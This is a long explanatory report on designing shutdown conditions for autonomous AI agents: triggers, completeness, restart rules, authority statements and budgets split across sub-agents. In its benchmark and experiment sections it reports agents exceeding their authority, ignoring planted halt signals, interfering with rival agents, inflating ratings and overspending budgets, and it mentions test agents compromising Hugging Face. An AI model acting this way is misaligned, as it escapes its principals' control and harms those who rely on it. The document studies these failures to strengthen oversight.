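# Shutdown conditions for autonomous AI agents: whether they cover every way of exceeding authority, and how they work when agents delegate

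## What a shutdown condition is and what it means for a set to be complete

An autonomous AI agent is software that works on a task over many steps and chooses those steps itself, with little human direction. Organisations that deploy agents usually set limits on them, such as a spending cap, an expiry date, a list of systems the agent may access, or an alarm for unusual behaviour. A shutdown condition turns such a limit into a rule for stopping. It specifies what to test for, which agents must stop if the test is positive, how they stop, and who may restart them. Most systems need several conditions, and somebody has to judge whether together they cover every way the agent could exceed its authority.

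### Agents and their authority

Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained to produce text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into an email, a database change or a payment, and turns the outcome back into input for the model. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, argues that the model's output has no effect until the program executes it, and that ordinary measures such as revoking a credential or closing an account will halt the program whatever the model writes.

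Agents also pass work to other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent sends a second to search for market news and company filings, a third extracts figures from the filings, a fourth runs code on those figures to find trends, and the first writes the summary. An agent that hands out parts of a task is an orchestrator, and the agents that receive the parts are sub-agents.

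An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent's authority is what the principal allows it to do: which actions, on what, for what purpose, how much, for how long, and with what right to delegate. This is usually narrower than what the agent can do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) points out that an agent that can spend money or delete a database does not have permission to do so for every goal, and that ordinary access control checks single operations without considering the goal behind them.

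Agents need limits because the principal cannot count on inspecting their plans first or stepping in later. Engineers can inspect a conventional program before it runs, but according to Foster, an agent generates its course of action while running, so there is no plan to inspect before then. Reid and colleagues cite the finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent goes wrong.

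### The parts of a shutdown condition

Suppose a purchasing agent has authority to buy office chairs for up to $5,000. One shutdown condition might say that if the next payment would take total spending past $5,000, the harness blocks the payment credential and halts the agent and every sub-agent it has started, and only the finance manager may restart them. The spending test is the trigger. The rest of the condition specifies the response, which agents it covers, and who may restart them.

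A shutdown condition can have a carefully written trigger and still be vague about its other parts, such as which agents it stops. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, distinguishes freezing one agent's task while the others continue from halting every agent on the job. Foster notes that an agent may spawn child agents that outlive it, and a condition that names only the parent would leave those children running. Which agents are stopped also depends on who does the stopping. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 700 agents that the developer OpenAI was testing compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion at its own end without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

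The response can also be less than a full halt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) designs a contractual "kill switch" for agents that allows for narrowing an agent's scope where termination would cause significant loss. Tomašev and colleagues propose a scale of responses, from slowing down particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity.

Restart gets the least attention. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop and none fully specified when operation may resume. Tomašev and colleagues give a loose rule: full operation resumes once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. A shutdown condition without a restart rule leaves the decision to whoever can restart the agent. That may well be the orchestrator, which could treat a stopped sub-agent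 as a failed task and launch a new copy.

Perez divides the matter differently, asking what one can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop, and whose knowledge counts. The questions of who may stop it and whose knowledge counts matter most when a person has to decide on the spot. In an automatic condition, the principal has already answered both by choosing the trigger and the data it reads. Developers are moving toward automatic shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes OpenAI's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

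### Three families of trigger

Triggers differ in what they read, and one can sort them into three families on that basis.

An economic trigger fires when a counted quantity passes a fixed limit. The quantity can be something such as money, calls, running time or tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill for model use). The $5,000 cap is one example, and a limit of two million tokens per order would be another.

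A structural trigger depends on the agent's recorded standing: its permissions, credentials, place in a chain of delegation, and number of sub-agents. It fires, for example, when the agent's credential expires or when the agent starts a fourth sub-agent although its grant allows three. Such triggers are needed because, as the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* observes, authority that was valid when the principal granted it may no longer be valid when the agent uses it. The paper adds that a person who loses authority halfway through a task stops, whereas an agent with no way to escalate the matter continues.

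A behavioural trigger depends on a judgement about what the agent is doing. A loop detector might find that the agent has sent the same query forty times and received the same answer. A monitor, often a second model that reads the first one's actions, might raise an alarm because a purchasing agent has opened the payroll files.

This sorting is a practical one, not an established taxonomy, and published lists tend to mix the kinds. The grounds for revocation in *Law at the Speed of AI* include structural conditions, such as the expiry of a legal instrument and replication without registration, but also a determination of breach, which is a judgement about conduct. Tomašev and colleagues list the frequency of transactions between agents alongside "anomalous" hoarding of resources by a group of agents. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, a trade article, pairs token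 spending limits with rate limiters.

Some triggers could fit two families. A limit on running time is economic because it meters a quantity, but the expiry of a grant on Friday is a matter of standing, even though both depend on a clock. A ceiling of 100 calls a minute is economic, while an alarm set off when the call rate jumps to ten times its usual level is closer to behavioural, because somebody had to decide what counts as usual. The exact placement of these triggers matters little. The families are useful because triggers in each tend to fail differently: a meter can be exact without detecting what the agent is using the resource for, a record can be out of date, and a judgement can be wrong.

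### What completeness means

Consider every run the agent could produce in a given deployment, where a run is the whole course of events from start to finish, sub-agents included. Call this set R. Let V be the runs in which the agent exceeds its authority, and let T be the runs in which at least one trigger fires in time. The set of triggers is complete when

V ⊆ T

or in words, when there is no run in which the agent exceeds its authority and every trigger either stays silent or fires too late.

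*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) provides a usable deadline for "in time": the commit point. An action executes at its commit point, after which the tool performing it can no longer revoke it on its own. For example, the mail server has accepted the email for delivery, or the request that captures the payment has been sent. A trigger is in time if it fires before the commit point of the excess. If a run contains several excesses, the strict reading uses the commit point of the first. A run with no excess has no deadline, so it is in T if the trigger fires at any point.

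The definition has to refer to runs as they would unfold if the triggers only logged their results and stopped nothing. Otherwise, a perfect set of triggers would prevent every excess that would have put a run in V, and an empty V would be no evidence of completeness. One would also measure completeness this way in practice.

In the chair example, suppose the only trigger is the $5,000 cap, and the agent buys a pair of headphones for $300. The purchase is outside the agent's authority but doesn't trigger the cap, so the run is in V but not in T. The set of triggers is therefore incomplete, even if the cap reliably catches overspending. T is the union of the runs that each trigger catches, so adding a trigger can enlarge T but never shrink it.

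Completeness is a claim about every run in V, so a single uncaught excess refutes it, but establishing it is much harder. If a tester stages 1,000 excesses and the triggers catch them all, the true miss rate for excesses of that kind could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and the test doesn't measure the miss rate for kinds that nobody thought to stage. There are also proven limits on what monitors can detect. If the principal never wrote down what the agent was for, V has no definite boundary, so the question of completeness has no answer.

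### Firing, firing in time, and taking hold

"The agent has a kill switch" can mean that a trigger will fire, that it will fire in time, or that the agent will stop once ordered to. V ⊆ T covers only the first two.

In the headphones example, the trigger failed to fire. Foster describes a case where it fires too late. An agent that watches over a cloud deployment detects an anomaly and responds by provisioning machines and calling diagnostic tools. The bill becomes visible only after the agent has overrun its budget, so a trigger based on the bill can't prevent the overrun. Foster concludes that enforcement has to act before the limit is exceeded, which for the purchasing agent means checking the price before releasing the payment instead of adding it to a total afterwards. Behavioural triggers can sometimes act in advance too. Perez cites a study of a monitor that detected 94.7% of violations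 with an average of 3.7 steps' warning. That is encouraging, but the monitor missed about one violation in nineteen, and some of those it detected may have come with hardly any warning.

Whether the stop takes effect is a separate question. Khan tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, five of which offer an approval gate before an action. In all five, pausing for approval held up one branch of the agent's work while an action in a parallel branch went through, so an operator could click "reject" after the action had already happened. The tests used small scripted workflows with no model involved, so they show that the fault exists and how it arises, but not how often it occurs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists a related fault, in which clicking "Allow" on a request still on the screen after the stop runs the step anyway. Strong AI systems are harder to stop because,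 as Axios notes, they run across many computers and have no single off switch.

An experiment in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) isolates this last question by planting a halt signal in a tool's output, so there was no doubt that the signal was present. When compliance was left to the agents, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%), and one model accounted for 20 of the 28. When the harness scanned each tool result and ended the loop itself, the stop held in all 120 trials. This difference was not due to better detection. The paper, which tests its own design, states that the harness gives no protection against an agent running outside the wrapped loop.

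### The price of completeness

A set that stops every agent the moment it starts is trivially complete. Then T = R, so every possible V lies within T, but no agent ever does any work. A claim of completeness must therefore include the rate of false stops, which are stops of agents that were within their authority. This rate is the share of runs outside V that fall in T. The union property is a disadvantage here, because adding a trigger can raise this rate but never lower it.

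Needless stops also do damage. Perez's simplest example is an escalator, where pressing the emergency button for no reason can injure riders. In a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. With agents, the loss is usually less dramatic and harder to see. Foster mentions half-finished plans and accumulated context that disappear on termination. Perez coded 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them, which is evidence of stopping too little. But a database of harms can't show how common needless stops are, because most of them would never be recorded in it.

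When excesses are rare, even a low false-stop rate can make most stops false. Suppose that 10 runs in 10,000 exceed the agent's authority. A set of triggers that catches all ten, with a false-stop rate of 1%, will also stop about 100 runs that were in order, so about ten stops in eleven will be false. A low rate is also hard to demonstrate. The harness in the halt-signal experiment produced no false stops in 60 control trials, but 60 trials alone cannot rule out a true rate of nearly 5%.

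A shutdown condition that causes ten false stops for each excess it catches is still worth having if an uncaught excess does more than ten times as much harm as a needless stop. That is likely for a purchasing agent whose false stops each take five minutes of the finance manager's time, but the same ratio could be disastrous for an agent halfway through moving a company's customer database.

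## Writing down the agent's authority and the ways it can be exceeded

Nobody can count missed excesses or false stops until the principal has stated the agent's authority, because both depend on what the agent was allowed to do. Suppose the chair-buying agent orders a $60 footrest and a trigger stops it. The trigger caught an excess if the agent was authorized only to buy office chairs, but this was a false stop if the agent was authorized to furnish the office, and the log would look the same either way.

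Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when checking the benchmark scoring in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. In one test, a user asked an agent to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent. It also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer counted the additions as an excess, while the model that scored the runs classified them as harmless context. Both judgments were based on the same facts about what the agent had sent, but they used different interpretations of what "dates" covered.

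The agent's permissions, which the system already records, can't settle whether an action is within its authority. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines a violation as an action that changes something and that the system permits but the agent's instructions don't assign. Permissions are broader than assignments because organisations usually grant permissions by role and assign work by task. For instance, an account may be able to cancel any job in a software project when the task concerns only one. Kanchi asserts that organisations cannot tailor permissions to every task at scale. Even if they could, they would first need a statement of the task.

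### Express and implied authority

Agency law has long covered what an agent may do when the principal hasn't spelled it out. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, applies that law to AI agents. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. This authority is express if the principal has stated it and implied if not.

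Implied authority includes acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook, an online platform for law textbooks, gives the example of an auctioneer, who may accept bids because that is how auctioneers sell goods. In another of its examples, someone told to repair brakes needs no separate permission to turn the wrench, but opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology would be far outside the instruction. Ordering the parts falls somewhere in between.

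The agent's belief must also come from the principal. In another Open Casebook example, an assistant who buys the principal a $5 coffee because of something in a magazine article probably has no actual authority to do so. A purchasing agent that adds a support plan because the supplier's website recommends one probably lacks actual authority too.

The legal test can't be used directly as a trigger because it depends on whether the agent's belief was reasonable, and Kolt notes that it is difficult and controversial to determine what an AI agent believes at all. A trigger has to be checkable against a record, so the principal should turn as much implied authority as possible into express authority before the agent starts. For example, the principal could state that a purchasing agent may open an account with a supplier but may not agree to a minimum term.

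Written instructions will always leave the agent some discretion. Kolt considers an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, what to sell, whom to sell to and how to advertise. More detail would help, but the agent would still have to interpret its instructions when it acts. Principals sometimes leave gaps deliberately, because they expect the agent to know better or because they can't foresee every contingency.

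Human agents owe a duty of loyalty, which covers many of these gaps. It forbids them from exploiting an ambiguity for personal benefit, so the principal need not write out every prohibition. Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default show this kind of loyalty to their users. If that is right, the principal of an AI agent has to write down more than an employer would for a trusted employee.

The principal can handle the remaining uncertainty by sorting foreseeable acts into those the agent may do, those it may not do, and those it must ask about first. In law, too, an agent can have a duty to seek clarification. Performing an ask-first act without approval exceeds the agent's authority, so complete shutdown conditions must cover it. The principal also needs a rule for unlisted acts, and the safer rule is to treat them as ask-first too. But each question takes up some of the time that delegation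 was meant to save.

### A purchasing agent's authority

Suppose a finance manager gives an agent $10,000 and 24 hours to buy cloud computing capacity for one project. It may buy from three approved suppliers, spend at most $2,000 per purchase, and use at most four sub-agents.

Many grants of authority leave some limits unspecified. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an owner allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the authority expires. The grant limits the amount and the time but doesn't specify what the agent may trade or for what purpose. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's boundary by data, tools, scope and time, with no separate entry for amounts or delegation. Grants can also carry conditions: *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes authority that applies only in a certain region,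 that requires approval from several principals, or that the agent may pass along only a fixed number of times.

The finance manager's instruction still has gaps. If the agent buys a subscription for $1,500 a month, the first payment is within every limit, but the seventh brings the total to $10,500, long after the 24 hours are over. The manager could close this gap by counting the full committed cost of each purchase against both spending limits when the agent makes the purchase. The 24 hours would then limit when the agent may place orders, not how long the capacity may run.

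The limit of four sub-agents is also ambiguous, because a sub-agent might start sub-agents of its own. The manager could specify that the limit is four in total, counting sub-agents at every level of the chain. The right to use sub-agents at all is also worth stating explicitly. According to Kolt, a human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached.

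Finally, the instruction doesn't mention what the agent may read. Looking through other projects' invoices would be a convenient way to compare prices and would cost no money. Under Kanchi's definition this would not be a violation, because reading changes nothing, but Cao and colleagues would count it as one if the invoices were off limits. Suppose the manager limits the agent to the project's own records and the suppliers' public price lists.

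### A checklist of excesses

Each part of the authority can be exceeded separately. The table gives one breach of each kind by the purchasing agent.

| Way of exceeding authority | Breach by the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| A forbidden action | It cancels capacity that the project already rents. |
| A forbidden object or counterparty | It buys $900 of capacity from a fourth supplier that offers a better price. |
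| Too much | It makes a single purchase of $2,400. |
| Too long | It places a $500 order in the 25th hour. |
| A permitted action for the wrong purpose | It buys $1,800 of capacity from an approved supplier and uses it for another project. |
| Delegating without the right to, or passing on more than it holds | It starts a fifth sub-agent, or it authorises a sub-agent to make a single purchase of $3,000. |
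| A total exceeded by several agents, each within its own limit | Four sub-agents, each with a limit of $3,000, make two purchases of $1,300 each and spend $10,400 together. |

Each of these runs can be within the agent's authority apart from the breach described. The order in the 25th hour, for example, can be for the right project, from an approved supplier and well below the spending limits. This makes the cases useful for testing, because if an agent breaks three limits at once and a trigger fires, the tester doesn't learn whether the triggers cover all three.

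The wrong-purpose case is hard to recognise at the time of purchase. The supplier, price and hour are in order, and the excess may not show until another project's work starts running on the new capacity. In the last case, no sub-agent exceeds its own limit. The first seven purchases total $9,100, and the eighth takes spending past $10,000. The sub-agent making that purchase may have no way to detect that it is the eighth.

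The checklist covers every part of the authority as defined here, with an extra entry for limits that several agents share. It also covers special conditions. For example, if the manager requires approval for purchases above $1,000, an unapproved purchase of $1,200 is a forbidden action. But the checklist can't cover anything that the statement of authority leaves out.

How an action is classed can depend on what the agent's instructions say. In an experiment by Kanchi, two agents each handled one security incident and competed for a shared slot, which went to the incident with the higher severity rating. Each agent could set its own incident's rating, so one could delay the other by exaggerating. Kanchi classes this as harm within the agent's authority, because the agent changed only its own incident. Neither of the two defences in the experiment detected it. If the agent's instructions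 had said that ratings must reflect actual severity, the same action would have been a permitted action for the wrong purpose.

### Staying within permissions and still violating expectations

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, build a whole system around cases of this kind. Their example is an agent with permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below that amount passes the permission check, but the owner may have expected the agent to consult a manager, to obtain the customer's consent, or to issue no refunds at all during certain periods. In their notation, the failure is an action α for which

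R(α) = Valid and α ∉ I

where R is the permission check and I is the set of actions that match the owner's intent.

AgentBound, a proposed system, checks each action before it runs against the agent's permissions, a set of rules signed by the owner, and the receiving site's description of what the action does there. It then permits the action, denies it or sends it for review. If the three checks give different results, the strictest applies. In one example, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but the owner's rules require a review, so the launch has to wait for a person's approval. That approval can satisfy the owner's rule, but it can't replace a permission the agent lacks.

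Kaul and colleagues have not yet published any test results, and they acknowledge that the system depends on the quality of its rules. I is the owner's actual intent, but AgentBound can check only the part the owner has written down. Suppose the purchasing agent makes a non-refundable reservation for $1,900 when a cancellable one was available at the same price. The finance manager may be annoyed, but the purchase is within every term of the agent's authority, so a complete set of triggers need not fire. If the manager wants such purchases stopped, the agent's authority has to include the preference for cancellable capacity.

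Owners also change their rules, so AgentBound fetches the latest version at the start of each work cycle and records which version it applied to each action. This record helps in judging completeness, because a purchase that was allowed at noon shouldn't count as exceeding the agent's authority just because the manager removed the supplier from the list at two o'clock.

The statement should also specify who may change or withdraw the authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, separates the power to revoke an agent's mandate from the power to shut it down. A customer may be able to revoke the mandate but still need the vendor that runs the agent to stop it.

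### How often agents exceed their authority

AuthorizationBench, an October 2026 preprint, measures how agents behave when nothing stops them from exceeding their authority. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. In a typical case, a user asks for suggestions on which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some of them itself.

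Every task puts some pressure on the agent to exceed its authority. The paper lists 14 kinds of pressure, including vague instructions, an expired instruction that still seems to apply, and a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Two are malicious: planted instructions to exceed that authority, and forged documents that appear to grant permission. The agent can always complete the task within its authority, and it can ask a simulated user for guidance.

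Zhang and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents that completed the task exceeded their authority about as often, in 19.1% of runs.

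The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. This is too strong, because the tasks come from known failures and all of them contain a pressure, which is not true of ordinary work. But the scoring counted only the actions listed for each task, so it would have missed any other excess. The runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, which leaves out anything that develops over days or through long chains of delegation.

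In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious ones, so screening for attacks would miss many of the excesses. In another 91 pairs, agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when doing so caused direct harm and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. A trigger based only on harm would therefore also miss many excesses.

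Agents that consulted the user before completing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The benchmark can't show that asking caused the difference, so this seems to support an ask-first list only tentatively. In 68% of the runs that contained both a question and an excess, the agent asked its first question after it had already exceeded its authority.

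Cao and colleagues found higher rates with a different benchmark of 648 tasks, each with a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. The most capable of the 13 models they tested took the shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The most common excess was reading data the task didn't require, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve a draft email. This would not count as an excess under a grant of authority that covers only spending.

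Cao and colleagues found that models that completed more tasks also exceeded their authority more often, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between the two. The choice of models may explain the difference. Most combinations in AuthorizationBench completed over 90% of the tasks, which leaves little variation for detecting a relationship, while Cao and colleagues included much weaker models. The model that exceeded its authority least often in their results, at a rate of 2.9%, completed only 27% of the tasks, so it may have stayed within its authority largely because it did so little.

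An agent given a written statement of its authority may still exceed it. In another of Kanchi's experiments, two agents competed to finish separate software releases, and each had a written record of which resources were its own. The system allowed them to interfere with each other's work. When the list of available actions left out interference, none of the three models tested interfered, although they still had the tool for it. When the list included interference and its payoff, and the agents were rewarded for beating each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs.

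Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, declined the same opportunity in all 100 runs. But they mostly cited harm to the other agent, and less often the limits of their own assignment. So it is unclear whether they would have been as careful about exceeding their authority when it harmed nobody, such as by deleting a few promotional emails that the user had only asked about.

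## Setting economic triggers: money, calls and time

Three of the breaches in the checklist involve quantities: the single $2,400 purchase, the order in the 25th hour, and the $10,400 that four sub-agents spend together. Economic triggers suit these cases because they only have to compare a number with a limit.

Without such a trigger, costs can build up for a long time before anybody notices. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts a second-hand story from late 2025 in which two research agents were stuck for eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending from public bug reports on 21 agent frameworks. Khan searched specifically for failures, so the collection shows that overspending recurs in unrelated projects but not how common it is.

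### What to count, and for whom

The purchasing agent pays suppliers out of the $10,000 and uses model tokens, which the finance manager's company pays for separately. If it compares prices all night without buying anything, the model bill grows while the $10,000 remains untouched, so each kind of spending must be tracked separately. Ye and Tan set separate limits on tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and money, and exceeding any one of them ends the run. A budget can also count the agent's effects. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of an agent that may make at most 20 changes to a live system.

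The manager needs a limit per purchase as well as a total. A per-purchase limit alone would let the agent make a hundred purchases of $1,900, and a total alone would let it spend $9,000 on one order. The payment company Stripe describes both kinds of limit in its guide to restricting cards, *Issuing spending controls*. If two limits overlap, the stricter one applies.

A limit can belong to an agent or to a task. Suppose the agent crashes after spending $6,000 and its replacement receives a fresh limit of $10,000. The task could then cost $16,000. Stripe prevents the equivalent problem with cards by counting spending on a replaced card against the limits of its replacement. For agents, the simplest solution is to attach the budget to the task, so that restarting an agent doesn't reset the budget. Caps set through a provider can also allow more spending than intended. According to Google Cloud's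 *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project, so an agent that uses two services under separate $10,000 caps could spend $20,000.

Time limits have a similar gap. *FAOPs* (2026), a formal treatment of agent workflows, points out that a local timeout doesn't limit the cost of a remote operation that keeps running. The purchasing agent may stop after 24 hours while a job it started on a supplier's computers keeps adding charges. The manager would need a second limit at the supplier's end.

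A trigger can send a warning or stop the agent. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which leave the agent running, from hard limits, which make the service refuse further requests. Ye and Tan suggest warning when the most heavily used allowance passes 80%. If the purchasing agent has used 18 of its 24 hours and $5,000 of its $10,000, the figure to compare with 80% is 75%, because it has used a larger share of its time than of its money. A warning is only useful if somebody can respond before the hard limit takes effect. If five agents together spend $1,000 a minute, a warning at $8,000 leaves two minutes before they reach the $10,000 limit.

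Ye and Tan also send warnings to the agent so that it can economise. A hard limit is still needed, because in research they cite, models often exceeded a tight token budget stated in their instructions.

### Allowing for a slow meter

Suppose the purchasing agent and its four sub-agents can each commit at most $200 a minute, and the meter runs one minute behind. They could commit another $1,000 before the meter shows it, so the trigger has to fire early:

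trigger = limit − agents × maximum rate × delay = $10,000 − 5 × $200 × 1 = $9,000

When the meter shows $9,000, actual spending may already be $10,000. The delay must also include the time needed to stop the agents. If that takes another 30 seconds, the trigger should be at $8,500. The calculation also depends on a structural limit on the number of sub-agents, because each additional one would require the trigger to be $200 lower for every minute of delay. If the agents are spending slowly, a $9,000 trigger will stop them with nearly $1,000 of their authority unused, which is a false stop.

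Actual delays vary widely. Stripe's totals can be up to 30 seconds old, so the trigger in this example would need to be $9,500. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announces spending caps for Google's Gemini models with a delay of about ten minutes, and users must pay for any overspending in that time. Five agents together spending $1,000 a minute could use up the entire $10,000 before the cap took effect, so no trigger above zero would be safe. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, typically updates its budget figures every 8 to 12 hours, far too slowly to stop these agents.

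Google Cloud advises customers to set a cap slightly below their true limit. This is enough only if spending is slow relative to the delay before the cap takes effect. Requests already running at that point still finish and incur charges. Prepaying doesn't remove the problem, since OpenAI warns users not to rely on a prepaid balance to stop spending instantly.

The formula also assumes that spending has a known maximum rate. But the finance manager allows single purchases of up to $2,000, and five agents could each make one at the same moment, again spending $10,000 within the delay. For large purchases, the harness has to check the budget before each payment.

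Even this check can fail if it doesn't set the money aside. Suppose $2,000 remains, and all five agents check the balance before any of them pays. Each finds enough for a $2,000 purchase and makes it, bringing total spending to $18,000. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a check from a reservation, which sets aside the maximum cost before the action and corrects the amount afterwards. Khan tested a similar race between agents sharing a budget. They overspent in all 30 runs with an ordinary shared counter, but never when a lock let only one agent use the counter at a time.

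Reserving the right amount is easy for a purchase with a fixed price but harder for a model call, whose cost isn't known until the call ends. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so a $1 call might need $5 available. A more accurate method reserved close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each call. Neither method gives a firm guarantee for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length may not cover. This exception is significant because many current agents run on such models.

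### Passing a budget to sub-agents

Ye and Tan propose a contract that sets out an agent's task and limits before it starts. It has seven parts, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The purchasing agent's contract could look like this:

| Part | Meaning | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| I | What the agent receives | The project's capacity requirements |
| O | What it must deliver, and to what standard | A list of purchases with receipts |
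| S | Skills and tools it may use | Price search and ordering |
| R | Resource limits | $10,000 and two million tokens |
| T | Start time and duration | 24 hours from the start |
| Φ | Criteria for success | The capacity covers the requirements |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract | A limit reached, cancellation, or an unrecoverable error |

An active contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. The framework permits spending up to and including the budget but also treats reaching the budget as a violation, so an agent that spent exactly its $10,000 budget would be within its limit and in violation at once. Declaring a violation only when spending exceeds the budget would remove the contradiction.

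For several agents, the framework adds a conservation rule. If agents 1 to n consume c₁ to cₙ of a resource and the total budget is B, then

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

and this must hold for every resource separately. An orchestrator can satisfy the rule by dividing its budget instead of copying it. If the purchasing agent and its four sub-agents each carry a copy of the $10,000 cap, they can spend $50,000 together without any of them exceeding its own cap. If each receives $2,000, they can spend at most $10,000. The orchestrator's own share has to shrink too. If it gives each sub-agent $2,000 but keeps its original cap of $10,000, the total is $18,000.

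Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected costs, and returning a finished agent's unspent money to a common pool. With a 10% reserve, each of the five agents would start with $1,800. None could make the $2,000 purchase that the manager allows, even though the total budget could cover it. An uneven division would help if the orchestrator knew in advance which sub-agent needed more.

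*Agent libOS* avoids this problem by charging each expense to the agent that incurs it and to every agent above it in the chain. An orchestrator with a $10,000 limit could have four sub-agents with limits of $3,000 each, and its own limit would still block the purchase that took them past $10,000. This requires a working connection to a shared ledger. Zhu and Wang prove that if agents may lose contact with each other, they can't all remain free to spend from one undivided budget without risking an overrun. Each agent needs its own share in advance.

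Ye and Tan tested the framework on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite in four experiments. In the first, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. They worked on each problem once under a contract with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. They used an average of 3,461 tokens with the contract and 34,606 without it, a reduction of 90%. The success rate was 52.9% with the contract and 60.0% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported variance is too low for any run under contract to have reached 50,000 tokens, so the token limit never stopped a run. The reduction must have come from the shorter round limit, the regular budget updates given to agents under contract, or both.

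In the second experiment, three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics, with at most 100,000 tokens to divide between them. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation rule, but they checked only that the agents' allocations added up to no more than the total. One agent allocated 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The 16,000-token overrun was larger than a 15% reserve would have been. Dividing the budget therefore keeps consumption within the total only if each agent stays within its own limit.

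In the third experiment, agents wrote messages for 24 crisis scenarios. Those with a contract used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality, and one agent without a contract kept evaluating its work and never submitted anything. In the fourth, agents tried 50 logic puzzles and solved 70% with a 30-second limit, 76% with 60 seconds and 86% with 90 seconds. They could also use more reasoning at the longer limits, so time may not explain the whole difference. But 26% of attempts ran out of time at 30 seconds, compared with 10% at 90 seconds, which suggests that a tight time limit can end a lot of useful work.

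Even a correctly divided budget can be overspent if the system returns money to it too early. In an example from Zhu and Wang, two agents may make one payment each. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends its own, but the confirmation is lost. After a while, the system assumes the payment failed and returns the money to the budget. The second agent spends that money, and then the first agent's payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments with authority for two.

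Zhu and Wang propose keeping the uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is reliable evidence of what happened, however long that takes. In their own tests, the limit held through crashes, repeated messages and late payments. The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules. The method may also leave money unusable. If a supplier never confirms whether a $2,000 order went through, the purchasing agent has only $8,000 of its $10,000 budget for everything else.

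### How many steps a budget allows

A budget also limits how long an agent can continue. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves this for an agent with budget B whose every step costs at least c. After N steps it has spent at least N × c, so at most B − N × c remains. The remainder can't be negative, because the system refuses any step the agent can't pay for. It follows that

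N ≤ B / c

rounded down to a whole number. At $0.05 a step, a budget of $10,000 allows up to 200,000 steps. At one step per second this is more than two days of work, so the purchasing agent's 24-hour limit would stop it first. Five agents working in parallel at that speed could take all 200,000 steps in about 11 hours. Either way, there is ample room for harm, or for a long loop of successful but useless calls, before the money runs out.

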